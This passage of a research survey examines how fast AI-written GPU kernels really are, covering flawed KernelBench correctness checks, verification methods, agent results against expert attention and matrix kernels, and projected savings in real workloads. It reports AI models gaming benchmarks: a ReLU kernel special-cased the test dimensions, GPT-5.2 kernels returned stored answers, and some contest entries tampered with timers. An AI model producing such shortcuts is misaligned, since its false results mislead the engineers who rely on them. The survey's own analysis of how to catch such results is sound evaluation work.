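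*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a slow reference affects reported speedups. KernelBench's reference had left off TF32, a mode that shortens 32-bit numbers slightly so that tensor cores can multiply them. The researchers turned it on, which takes one line of PyTorch, and added stricter correctness tests. They gave seven models five independent tries at each task, with no feedback, and kept each model's fastest correct kernel. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times to 0.88. Its kernels still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, but their slowdowns on the rest outweighed those gains.

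On level 2, the faster reference lowered the figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. Most of the inflation there came from comparing against an unfairly slow reference, and little came from cheating.

GPT-5.5's kernels did better when both they and PyTorch used 16-bit numbers, averaging 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on level 2. Multiplication takes less time with 16-bit numbers, so the memory traffic that fusion removes accounts for a larger share of the running time. But Zhang and colleagues compared the kernels only with PyTorch's default mode. They acknowledge that PyTorch's compiler, which also fuses operations, would have been harder to beat.

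### Wrong kernels that pass

KernelBench's correctness check has a flaw that is easiest to see in its formula. Let *y* be a number in the reference output, *ŷ* the same number in the new kernel's output, and *τ* the tolerance. The kernel passes if, for every number,

$$|y - \hat{y}| \le \tau + \tau\,|\hat{y}|$$

If the kernel returns only zeros, the condition becomes |*y*| ≤ *τ*, so the kernel passes whenever no correct value is larger in magnitude than the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues found that this was true of four of the first 60 problems at 16-bit precision, where *τ* is 0.01, and two at 32-bit precision, where *τ* is 0.0001.

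Softmax is the worst case. The task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers, and every output row must add up to 1. The average correct value is therefore about 0.0000025, roughly 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance. Two wrong kernels passed the correctness check. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. Its measured speed was a believable 1.741 times PyTorch's, and the researchers regarded it as their best result for two days.

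The other kernel was measured as 283 times faster than PyTorch. It had written only 0.3% of its output, and its rows added up to 0.0026, as expected if it had filled in 1,024 numbers per row and stopped. The researchers investigated it only because the speed was impossible. A correct kernel has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many, which is 6.4 gigabytes in all. This takes over 4 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes a second, the rate they give as achievable on their A100 GPU. For the speedup to be real, PyTorch would have needed more than a second.

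METR had noticed the problem in February 2025 and dropped every task whose outputs all lay within 0.01 of zero. KernelBench's maintainers repaired many tasks later that year, but one of their repairs may have made this flaw worse. Dozens of tasks had finished in microseconds, so the fixed delay in launching a kernel hid real differences in speed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* therefore enlarged the inputs, but softmax outputs get smaller as rows get longer. The test of Stanford's May 2025 softmax kernel had a similar problem. Each row held 65,536 numbers, so a kernel that returned only zeros would also have passed at a tolerance of 0.01. A 12% gain is plausible, but passing the check was no evidence that the kernel was correct.

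The two softmax kernels look like ordinary bugs, since the search that produced them was not optimising for speed. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel is harder to excuse. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changed nothing in the test inputs, which were all between 0 and 1. The kernel checked whether its input had exactly the benchmark's dimensions and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a 374-fold speedup. For any other dimensions it ran a real ReLU kernel, so varying only the input's size would not have exposed the problem.

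### Checks that catch false speedups

Researchers now combine several checks, because each misses something:

| Check | How it works | A case it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | Divide the size of the error by the size of the correct output, and reject anything above 2% | All zeros, an error of 100% |
| Share of output written | Compare the share of nonzero values with the reference | The softmax kernel that wrote 0.3% |
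| Known properties | Test a rule the output must obey, such as rows adding up to 1 | The chunked softmax, with rows adding up to 384 |
| Hidden tests | Repeat the test with inputs tripled, divided by 100, and negated | The ReLU shortcut, which fails on negative numbers |
| Physical speed limit | Reject any time below the minimum the chip needs | The softmax kernel at 283 times |
| Re-timing | Time both programs again in a fresh process | Three of GPT-5.6's claimed speedups |

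Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of their first three checks catches both softmax kernels. That seems overstated. The chunked kernel filled its whole output, so the share of output written would have looked normal.

Hidden tests also catch unintentional numerical errors. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which avoids a pass through memory but loses precision. The kernel passed on inputs between 0 and 1 but failed when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs.

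The physical limit is the larger of two times, the time for the arithmetic and the time for moving the data:

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bytes per second}}\right)$$

In an example from KernelBench's maintainers, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 137 billion operations and moves about 96 megabytes of data. On an H100, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

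Most false kernels don't appear fast enough to be caught by a check for speeds beyond the hardware's physical limit. In the Nvidia paper *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 59 KernelBench tasks and found that few of the false kernels beat that limit. They caught far more by having a language model read each kernel and judge whether it did the required work. Without these filters, the average speedup of one GPT-5.2 agent would have been 5.34 times instead of 2.85. Stronger models tended to cheat more. GPT-5.2 often wrote kernels that returned a stored answer without reading the input, while weaker models rarely got such kernels past the tests. Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts usually kept it.

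Re-timing guards against luck and interference, but a careless check can also reject a good kernel. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a real speedup because they had written their own timing loop, which let the GPU's clock slow down between trials. They also mistakenly gave the reference and the new program different random parameters, which made three correct convolution kernels appear wrong.

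New exploits still keep appearing. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found entries in live kernel-writing competitions that tampered with the timer (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*).

### What remains of the early claims

The claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations have not held up. Sakana's less publicised original median, 1.34 times over all tasks, did better. It is not far from the 1.49 times left after the clean-up, although the second figure is an average from a newer system. The false results were concentrated among the largest speedups, which also made the news.

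Some big speedups are real. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for GELU, another simple operation, that fused seven separate kernels into one. It ran 8.5 times as fast as the reference and passed every hidden test. GPT-5.6's verified speedups go up to 3.06 times. In one of them, PyTorch multiplied two full matrices and discarded half of the result, while the new kernel computed only the half it needed. Gains like these depend on waste in the reference that a compiler or a careful engineer could often remove.

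GPT-5.6's median speedup of 1.235 times is probably the fairest single figure for level 1, because Agarwal and colleagues used 16-bit numbers and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. Their counts are inconsistent, though, because they report 22 faster kernels both before and after verification but say that re-timing removed three. The median also covers only the faster kernels. Where the AI's kernel is slower, a user can keep PyTorch's. If all 56 operations took equally long and each of the 22 faster kernels gained the median, using those 22 would cut the total time by about 7.5%. Real workloads divide their time very unevenly, so the actual saving could be much smaller or larger.

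Longer searches produce larger speedups than this. The Nvidia agents had 40 attempts at each task and averaged a 2.85 times speedup after filtering. Part of that may come from lower precision, since KernelBench's references use 32-bit numbers by default. Faster kernels can also use more memory. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels raised peak memory use, which can reduce the number of requests a chip handles at once. Beating PyTorch is also easier than beating the kernels already running on thousands of chips, which specialists have often spent months tuning by hand.

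## AI agents against the best hand-written kernels

AI agents have beaten some of the best hand-written kernels. On standard attention, which specialists have tuned for years, the lead is about 3% on average and 10.5% at best. It is much larger on newer operations that specialists have had less time to tune. Matrix multiplication is harder. One team's agents wrote a kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip that reached only 86% of the speed of Nvidia's own library.

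### What an attention kernel does

Attention lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The kernel multiplies a token's query by the keys of the other tokens, which gives one score for each of them. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the average of the values with those weights. If the rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a query, then

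$$O = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The table of scores, *QK*ᵀ, is a problem because of its size. For a text of 32,768 tokens, it has over a billion entries and takes up 2.1 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry, while the queries take up about 8 megabytes if each has 128 numbers. A simple kernel writes the whole table to slow memory and reads it back, leaving the arithmetic units idle. FlashAttention, a kernel design from 2022, avoids storing the full table by working through the keys in blocks. It keeps a running total and the highest score so far, and rescales its partial result whenever a later block contains a higher score.

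Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, so an expert tries to keep the chip's matrix units (the tensor cores) constantly busy. One group of threads loads the next block of data while another has the matrix units multiply the current one. Other groups compute the softmax and do the rescaling. If one group is late, the matrix units sit idle. The expert has to time the handovers between groups and divide the registers, the small storage closest to the arithmetic units, so that every group has enough.

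### AVO against FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN

The best hand-written attention kernels for the B200 are FlashAttention-4, which is open source, and the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's closed library. Each took months of manual work. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent at Nvidia beat both.

AVO stands for agentic variation operators. In AlphaEvolve, the language model only proposes edits within a fixed loop, whereas in AVO a coding agent, here based on Claude Opus 4.6, runs the whole loop. The agent can study its earlier versions, read hardware manuals, measure where the code loses time and fix bugs before it commits a new version. A separate mechanism redirects it when it stops making progress. The agent worked on attention for seven days without human help, explored more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions.

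Most language models use causal attention, in which the model processes each token without using later ones. For causal attention, the final kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN at the four text lengths used in the search. Without the causal restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and matched both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 on short ones.

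The 10.5% is therefore a best case. On causal attention, the agent's kernel beat the speeds that FlashAttention-4's developers had published by 3.7% to 8.8%. Chen and colleagues also tested it on 80 combinations of batch size, length and masking, most of them new to the agent. It was on average 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10.0% faster than cuDNN, but it was slower than FlashAttention-4 in 6 cases and slower than cuDNN in 12. Someone who already used the faster of the two in each case would gain at most 3% on average.

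The biggest improvement came from changing the rescaling step. The agent's kernel had been checking whether the highest score had changed so that it could skip rescaling if not, but the check made threads wait for one another. The new version always rescales, multiplying by 1 when nothing has changed, which made the kernel 8.1% faster on non-causal attention and 1.6% faster on causal attention. Another gain came from moving a few registers from the softmax threads to thread groups that were short of them.

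This is expert-level work, but the agent built on experts' earlier work. It had FlashAttention-4's source code and divided registers the way that kernel does until it found a better division. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of such reference material on two other operations. Removing the material made the agent's kernels 2% and 14% slower, while removing the redirecting mechanism made them 88% and 48% slower. The attention result also covers only the forward pass, and training needs the backward pass too.

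On other operations the margins vary widely:

| Operation | Expert baseline | Chip | AVO's speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle attention, used in protein models | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | B300 | About 1.05 times |
| 4-bit grouped matrix multiplication | OpenAI's Triton version | B200 | 1.10 times |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's own kernel | B200 | 1.49 times |
| 8-bit mixture-of-experts layer | FlashInfer-Bench reference | B200 | 1.60 times |
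| Gated DeltaNet, a cheaper substitute for attention | Flash Linear Attention | B300 | Up to 4.1 times |

The experts kept their lead in at least one case. On the older H100, AVO had about 11 hours per task and beat the expert kernel on only 10.5% of the workloads for processing prompts with DeepSeek's variant of attention.

### The TriMul contest

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that keeps training a language model while it works on a single problem. The model gets a larger reward for faster kernels. The researchers tried the system on a contest held by GPU MODE, a community of kernel programmers. The task was to write a kernel for TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

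TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, 15% less than the best human entry's 1,371. Continued training was essential, because without it the best of 25,600 kernels from the same model took 5,390 microseconds. The lead was wider on the A100 (2,198 against 4,532 microseconds) and on AMD's MI300X (1,556 against 2,516). The paper's claim of more than 15% improvement on every chip is wrong for the B200, where its own figures (914 against 1,039) give 12%.

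TriMul was an easier target than FlashAttention-4. The second-best human entry on the H100 took 2,368 microseconds, so only one person had come close. TTT-Discover's kernel won by fusing many small steps, and it left the large matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, Nvidia's hand-tuned library. GPU MODE's organisers thought the best human entries used the same strategy but executed it less well. They also warned that storing intermediate results in 16 bits could cause numerical problems in a full workload. In a second contest, on DeepSeek's variant of attention, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

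Other systems soon beat the record. *Aster* (2026) reports 1,114 microseconds on the H100, and *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reports 1,129. *EurekAgent* (2026) found that both its kernel and the best entry on the contest's leaderboard were faster than TTT-Discover's on the A100.

These rankings are approximate. *Evolving in Thought Space* timed TTT-Discover's kernel at 1,262 microseconds on its own setup, 9% longer than the published figure. That difference is about half of TTT-Discover's lead over the best human.

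### Scoring against the hardware's limit

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) scores kernels against the shortest time the chip would allow, which engineers call the "speed of light" (SOL). Unlike a comparison with a rival kernel, this shows how much faster a kernel could still become. The benchmark has 235 tasks from 124 AI models, including training operations and 4-bit arithmetic, all timed on a B200.

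The limit comes from the same formula used to detect impossible speedups. For a chain of operations, it assumes perfect fusion, so intermediate results never leave the chip. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a program can calculate this limit for any PyTorch code. A language model translates the code into simple loops, and the program checks that both versions give the same output. Ordinary software then counts the operations and bytes. The language model is used only for translation because it is unreliable at estimating limits. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the limits directly, it was right on 83% of KernelBench tasks but only 38% of those at level 3.

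The score compares three times: the kernel's, that of a baseline, and the limit.

$$S = \frac{t_{\text{base}} - t_{\min}}{(t_{\text{kernel}} - t_{\min}) + (t_{\text{base}} - t_{\min})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 closes half the gap and scores 0.67.

Speedup over PyTorch is a poor guide to how close a kernel is to the limit. Across the benchmark's workloads, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures (0.10 on logarithmic scales). If the PyTorch code is very inefficient, a kernel can be ten times as fast and still take more than ten times as long as the limit. Among kernels three times as fast as PyTorch, some had closed less than a fifth of the gap to the limit and others more than four-fifths. An engineer deciding whether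 to keep optimizing needs to know how much of that gap remains. The limit also stays fixed, while PyTorch gets faster with new releases.

The score still depends on its baseline, which Lin and colleagues keep secret and may replace. Their agents reached a median score of 0.732 against plain PyTorch, after checks removed 14.5% of submissions for cheating. The best of these kernels then became the new baseline, so a kernel that scores 0.55 against it can be faster than one that scored 0.73 against PyTorch.

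### Cursor's agents and matrix multiplication

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, worked with Nvidia to try a team of agents on all 235 tasks. The agents worked for three weeks on 27 B200s. One agent planned and the others wrote kernels. Wilson Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that the kernels were on average 38% faster than the baseline. The kernels beat the baseline on 149 tasks and were more than twice as fast on 45.

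But the baseline was PyTorch code that another AI agent had optimised, so the 38% doesn't show how agents compare with human experts. It does suggest that a team of agents can do better than a single agent. *KernelArc* (2026) found the same on one task from the benchmark, where a single agent stalled at a score of 0.441 and a team reached 0.546.

Cursor also compared two kernels with expert code. One was an attention kernel for processing prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It ran 84% faster than the version in FlashInfer, an open-source library of hand-written kernels for serving language models, and scored 0.97. In a working serving system, it shortened the wait for the first token by 3%. That is slightly more than the 2.3% maximum implied by Amdahl's law, since Cursor says this operation takes 2% to 5% of the prompt-processing time.

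The other was a matrix-multiplication kernel that the agents wrote from scratch. Overall, it reached 86% of the speed of cuBLAS, but it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS when one of the matrices had few rows, as happens when a model generates text for a few users at a time. The overall shortfall matters more for training, which consists largely of big multiplications.

Han, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* that their agents' kernels matched or surpassed the cuBLAS library in several cases, though on the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They also cite an earlier system, CUDA-L2, whose matrix multiplication kernels outperformed cuBLAS.

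### From failed compilations to contest results

*FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, January 2026) tests kernels on requests recorded while real models were serving text. It found that the models writing the kernels often failed to produce working code. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate at 83.9%, followed by o3 at 71.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 48.8%. Most errors were failures to compile. The models also struggled to use the chip-specific features that the fastest hand-written kernels depend on.

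The benchmark became the basis of a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference, run on B200s. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reported a mixture-of-experts kernel that ran 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's in the official evaluation. Nobody on Luo's team wrote or reviewed the kernel code. The best entry in the track where people worked alongside agents reached 1.68 times FlashInfer's speed.

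People still mattered to the result. The team chose references, set rules against cheating and stepped in when the search stalled. Left alone, the agents kept making small adjustments after these stopped helping, and sometimes undid a good change because of an unrelated bug. The finished kernel also uses existing libraries for some multiplications. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), from another team in the contest, found that its fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels than agents working with people.

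The progress since January is real, but better models explain only part of it. Luo's team used the newer Claude Opus 4.6 but also ran a far longer search, using about a billion tokens for the mixture-of-experts kernel alone. FlashInfer was also a weaker baseline for some operations. On two parts of DeepSeek's sparse attention, the team measured speedups over FlashInfer of 18 and 21 times, which suggests that experts had hardly tuned these operations for the contest's workloads. Measured against PyTorch, the larger speedup would have been 1,101 times, mostly because the PyTorch version was so slow.

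### Do agents supply the design?

An agent that beats an expert may have had a better idea or carried out a known one more thoroughly. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in *D2K-BENCH* (October 2026). They chose 26 tasks in which an expert kernel saves work through a clever design. Five models attempted each task twice on a B200, once with a written explanation of the expert's design but without the code.

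One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training. Muon transforms a wide matrix in five steps, and the obvious program multiplies with the full matrix twice per step. The expert design works mostly with a smaller square matrix and uses the wide one only when necessary. This cuts the large multiplications from ten to four but adds some small ones.

The table gives the average speed of each model's kernels as a percentage of the speed of the experts' kernels, calculated from the paper's scores. A failed task counts as half the speed of the benchmark's AI-written baseline.

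| Model | Without the expert's design | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 59% |

Until recently, then, agents needed the experts' ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the experts once it was given their design, so it could evidently implement most of what it had failed to find on its own. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without help, but its kernels were still 24% faster when it was given their design.

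Li and colleagues also asked each model for a written design and had another language model grade it. GPT-5.6 Sol's designs scored 72 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra's scored 73, but GPT-6 Astra's kernels were twice as fast. If the grades are reliable, the difference in speed comes mainly from implementation rather than design.

GPT-6 Astra's win has some qualifications. The agents knew the exact input sizes and could tailor a version to each, while a single expert implementation had to cover all the sizes in a task. The experts' code comes mostly from public projects, so the models may have seen it in training. But the agents had to write in Triton, which gives less control over the chip than CUDA.

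The search is cheap. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $24 per task without the design and $32 with it. At the same average price per token, the billion tokens used for Luo's mixture-of-experts kernel would cost about $1,400.

### How much room is left

The kernels that experts have tuned hardest have little room for improvement. AVO's attention kernel peaked at 1,668 trillion operations a second on Nvidia's B200, or 74% of the chip's rated peak of about 2,250 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic. A kernel doing the same arithmetic at that precision could be at most 1.35 times as fast. Even that is unlikely, because attention includes a softmax step that the chip's matrix units can't compute. In Luo's mixture-of-experts kernel, the chip's processors were already busy 95% to 97% of the time during the two main multiplications on long inputs. Luo's team expects further gains to come mainly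 from moving less data between steps.

Less common operations have more room for improvement. The median score in Cursor's experiment was 0.56, so a typical kernel had closed only about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the limit. Huang and colleagues calculate a much larger remaining gap on SOL-ExecBench, where the limit is on average 10 to 36 times faster than the "best achieved" time, depending on the type of task. They do not identify the kernels behind those times, so the comparison may include code that nobody had tuned much.

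Much of that gap is also impossible to close. The simple limit assumes that the chip's fast memory can hold everything, so each number moves only once. When Huang and colleagues accounted for the memory's real size, the possible speedup over PyTorch on KernelBench's single operations fell from 4.3 times to 1.9. The limit also leaves out the delay in launching a kernel. One of Huang and colleagues' small examples has a limit of 0.82 microseconds on an H100, while launch delays and scheduling alone kept Luo's fastest kernels at about 2 microseconds on a B200.

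Even where kernels can still be made faster, the faster code can be hard to check. The agents in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which also competed on SOL-ExecBench, wrote kernels with a median length of about 7,000 lines. People can't review kernels that long as fast as the agents produce them.

A better algorithm can beat the limit, because the limit applies to the operations in the original program. On the Muon task, three models found ways to use fewer operations, and some of their kernels ran faster than the supposed minimum time. The scoring formula then gave values above 1 or below 0, and Li and colleagues stopped using it.

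## How much of a real workload better kernels can speed up

Faster kernels for everything except matrix multiplication and attention could save roughly 1% to 2.5% of a language model's running time, and about 9% of a recommender's. Matrix multiplication and attention take around 80% of a language model's time, so making them 5% faster would save more, about 3.8%. Agents have found this hard. When researchers let them rewrite the kernels of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, its throughput rose by 2% at best.

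### Where the time goes

Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long each kernel ran in seven workloads on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They sorted the kernels into three groups:

- **Already optimal:** matrix multiplication from cuBLAS, attention from FlashAttention, and convolutions (the main operation in image networks) from cuDNN.
- **Addressable:** simpler operations, such as normalisation, softmax, sums, table lookups, and functions applied to one number at a time.
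- **Overhead:** copying data or rearranging it in memory.

They sorted the kernels into groups by name, which is approximate, and had to correct one mistake. The groups covered at least 99.5% of the time in each workload.

| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Everything else | Projected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, serving | 85.9% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
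| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, serving | 79.8% | 16.8% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 25.6% | 6.2% |
| Image classifier, serving | 36.8% | 46.1% | 17.1% | not given |
| Image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 15.7% | not given |
| Recommender, serving | 37.4% | 58.2% | 4.4% | 8.6% |

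The recommender (DLRM, which predicts which items a user will click on) and the image classifier (ResNet-50) both spend much of their time in one or two operations. A single normalisation step takes 44.5% of the classifier's training time, and one kernel that looks up rows in a table and adds them together takes 37.4% of the recommender's serving time. Improving just one such operation can therefore save a lot of time. In the language models, better kernels can speed up less of the total time, and that time is spread across more operations.

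### From share to saving

Since a user would keep the old kernel wherever the AI's is slower, the projection multiplies three factors. Let *a* be the addressable share, *w* the win rate (the share of tasks on which the AI's kernel is faster), and *k* the median speedup among the winners. Then

$$\text{share of running time saved} = a \, w \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Agarwal and colleagues measured *w* and *k* for recommenders on 12 tasks they built for the purpose. AI-written kernels won on five of them, a rate of 41.7%, with a median speedup of 1.552 times. For serving the recommender, this gives

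$$0.582 \times 0.417 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.552}\right) \approx 0.086$$

The largest speedup, 6.9 times, came from a kernel that does eight table lookups at once and writes the combined result directly. PyTorch did the lookups separately and then joined the results in another step. Language models have no similar set of steps to fuse into one kernel.

The projections for language models are probably too high. The paper describes its projections as using results from the same domain, but the figures for language models can only be reproduced with the recommender's win rate and speedup. GPT-5.6's results on KernelBench, 22 wins in 56 tasks and a median speedup of 1.235 times, seem a better match. Using them cuts the projected savings roughly in half, to 0.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and to 1.2% for training the smaller model and 1.3% for serving it. The paper's abstract also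 gives a figure of roughly 1% for language models.

The formula assumes that speedups are spread evenly over the running time. In the recommender they can't be, because one kernel takes up so much of that time. If the AI made that kernel 1.552 times as fast, the total saving would be about 16%, and if it failed on that kernel, the saving would be about 3%. The projected 8.6% is an average of these two outcomes, and a company running the model would get one or the other.

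Win rates also depend on the chip, and Agarwal and colleagues tested only the A100. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran AI-written kernels on several GPUs, and its results suggest that testing on the A100 favoured the AI-written code. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20, another Nvidia chip.

### Why larger models have less to gain

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Normalisation does a fixed amount of computation per number, so its total computation grows in proportion to the width. A matrix multiplication combines every number in the list with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the computation for normalisation and quadruples it for matrix multiplication. Adding layers doesn't change the ratio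 between the two.

This fits the drop in addressable share from 16.8% in the smaller language model to 8.9% in the larger one, where four cuBLAS kernels take up 82.8% of the running time. The models that cost the most to run thus have the smallest share of time in operations that the AI's kernels could speed up. But this compares only two models from different families, each profiled with one batch size and one text length.

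*PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar breakdown for a 32-billion-parameter model on four A100s. Matrix multiplication and attention took 81% of the time when the model was processing prompts and 83% when it was generating text, while normalisation and activation functions took only 5% to 6%. Communication between the GPUs took 12% of the time for prompts and 6% for generation, so for prompts it was a bigger target than normalisation and activation functions. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) likewise finds that matrix multiplication dominates both phases.

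Longer texts further shrink the share of the work that better kernels can speed up, because the time spent on attention grows faster than the time spent on other operations. In the training runs that *Chopper* (2025) examines, attention takes about as long as the biggest matrix multiplications and overtakes them as the texts get longer.

Newer model designs may have the opposite effect. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) counts the kernels in one layer of three OpenAI models: 13 in GPT-2, 17 in GPT-3 and 21 in the recent GPT-OSS. Many of the added kernels are small steps that prepare data for attention or choose which experts will process a token. Matrix multiplication still takes the most time in GPT-OSS, but by a much smaller margin than in the older models. These measurements come from a model serving one user on a workstation GPU, though, and small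 steps probably matter less in a service that handles many requests together.

The training profile also needs an adjustment. The optimizer step, which updates every parameter after the model processes a batch of text, took 18.2% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues consider this step impossible to speed up. It moves 88 gigabytes in 56 milliseconds, about as fast as the A100's memory allows.

These figures imply that processing the batch and updating the parameters took about 0.31 seconds in total. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the batch can't have held more than about 1,100 tokens. Developers of large models use batches of millions of tokens, spread over many chips, so the update takes a far smaller share of the time. If the update is left out, the addressable share would be almost 20%, and the saving would be 1.5% with the KernelBench figures and 2.9%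 with the recommender's. These estimates don't include the time that chips in a large run spend exchanging data.

### If multiplication and attention can be improved

All these projections assume that nobody can improve the kernels labelled "already optimal". That is the assumption with the most influence on the result. Suppose such kernels take 80% of the running time and become 5% faster:

$$0.80 \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{1.05}\right) \approx 0.038$$

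The 3.8% saving is larger than any the paper projects for language models. The assumption may be wrong, because AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training came from a matrix-multiplication kernel, and an agent wrote an attention kernel that was on average 3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

*CUDA-L2* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with a larger reward for faster kernels, and had the model write 16-bit matrix multiplications for 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, its kernels were on average 19.2% faster than cuBLAS. Against a tougher baseline, the fastest of up to 100 variants that Nvidia's library suggests for each size, they were 11.4% faster on average and were faster at 793 of the 1,000 sizes.

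If the four kernels that dominate the 70-billion-parameter model became 11.4% faster, the model's running time would fall by 8.5%. That is almost as much as if all its addressable operations took no time. The true saving would probably be smaller, because the 11.4% gives equal weight to every matrix size, from 64 rows or columns to 16,384, and large models spend most of their time on big multiplications. Newer chips may also be harder to optimize for, as Cursor's agents reached only 86% of cuBLAS's speed overall on the B200.

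A different algorithm can speed up a kernel more than tuning can. Strassen's method, for example, divides each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. It needs extra additions, and the memory traffic they cause often cancels the gain. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reduces that traffic by fusing the steps, and uses a simple performance model to decide when such a method is worthwhile. Its multiplications ran 7.6% to 17.9% faster than those of standard libraries, and three large models, including DeepSeek-R1, processed their inputs 11% to 18% faster. People designed this system, so its gains don't count as savings from AI-written code, but they show that even standard matrix multiplication can still be made faster.

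### Kernels for production workloads

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, took their workloads from live services at Alibaba, whereas Agarwal and colleagues chose their own. They traced clusters running about 20 models on more than 10,000 accelerators in total, some of them Nvidia H20s and the rest a non-Nvidia chip that the paper doesn't identify. From 1,303 recordings, they built a benchmark of 30 operations with 440 input shapes and weighted each operation by its share of chip time.

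One attention operation accounts for 36.1% of the total weight, and the top five operations, all forms of attention or matrix multiplication, account for 64%. The other operations have a larger share here than in the A100 profiles of language models. This may be because the benchmark has no plain 16-bit matrix multiplication, and its weights cover only the operations it includes.

Yang and colleagues gave the tasks to six AI models. On average, the models' code was correct on between 46% (GLM-5.1) and 92% (Claude Opus 4.7) of an operation's shapes. Some of this code passed by calling PyTorch or an existing library. Qwen3.7-Max's code was correct on 85% of shapes but spent only 44% of its running time in kernels the model had written.

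None of the models beat the kernels that Alibaba already used. On the median operation, Claude Opus 4.7's code ran at 0.99 times their speed, GPT-5.5's at 0.85 times, and the other four models' at 0.12 to 0.33 times. GPT-5.5 had the best weighted score, at only 10.7% of the speed the hardware would allow. The test was deliberately hard, because the models had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that hardly appears in their training data. Newer models have also been released since.

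The researchers then built an agent that measures where a kernel loses time, looks up optimisation techniques in a library of notes and example kernels, and revises the code. They tested it on three operations, using one input shape for each. The agent's kernels ran 1.17 to 1.31 times as fast as Alibaba's when it used Claude Opus 4.7, and 1.06 to 1.20 times as fast when it used Qwen3.7-Max.

These three operations make up 5.5% of the weighted time. If the speedups held for every shape, they would save about 1.1% with Claude and 0.5% with Qwen. Each figure comes from a single timed run, and in one case the production kernel was easy to beat because an awkward input size kept it to 36% of the hardware's limit.

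Two of the three operations are forms of attention, so the result is further evidence that attention kernels can be improved. The agent did not attempt the attention operation that takes 36.1% of the time. Speeding that up by 1.17 times would save 5.2%, more than the agent saved on the other three combined. All the tests ran on the unnamed chip, and the benchmark covers only serving, so it gives no evidence about training.

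### Kernels swapped into whole models

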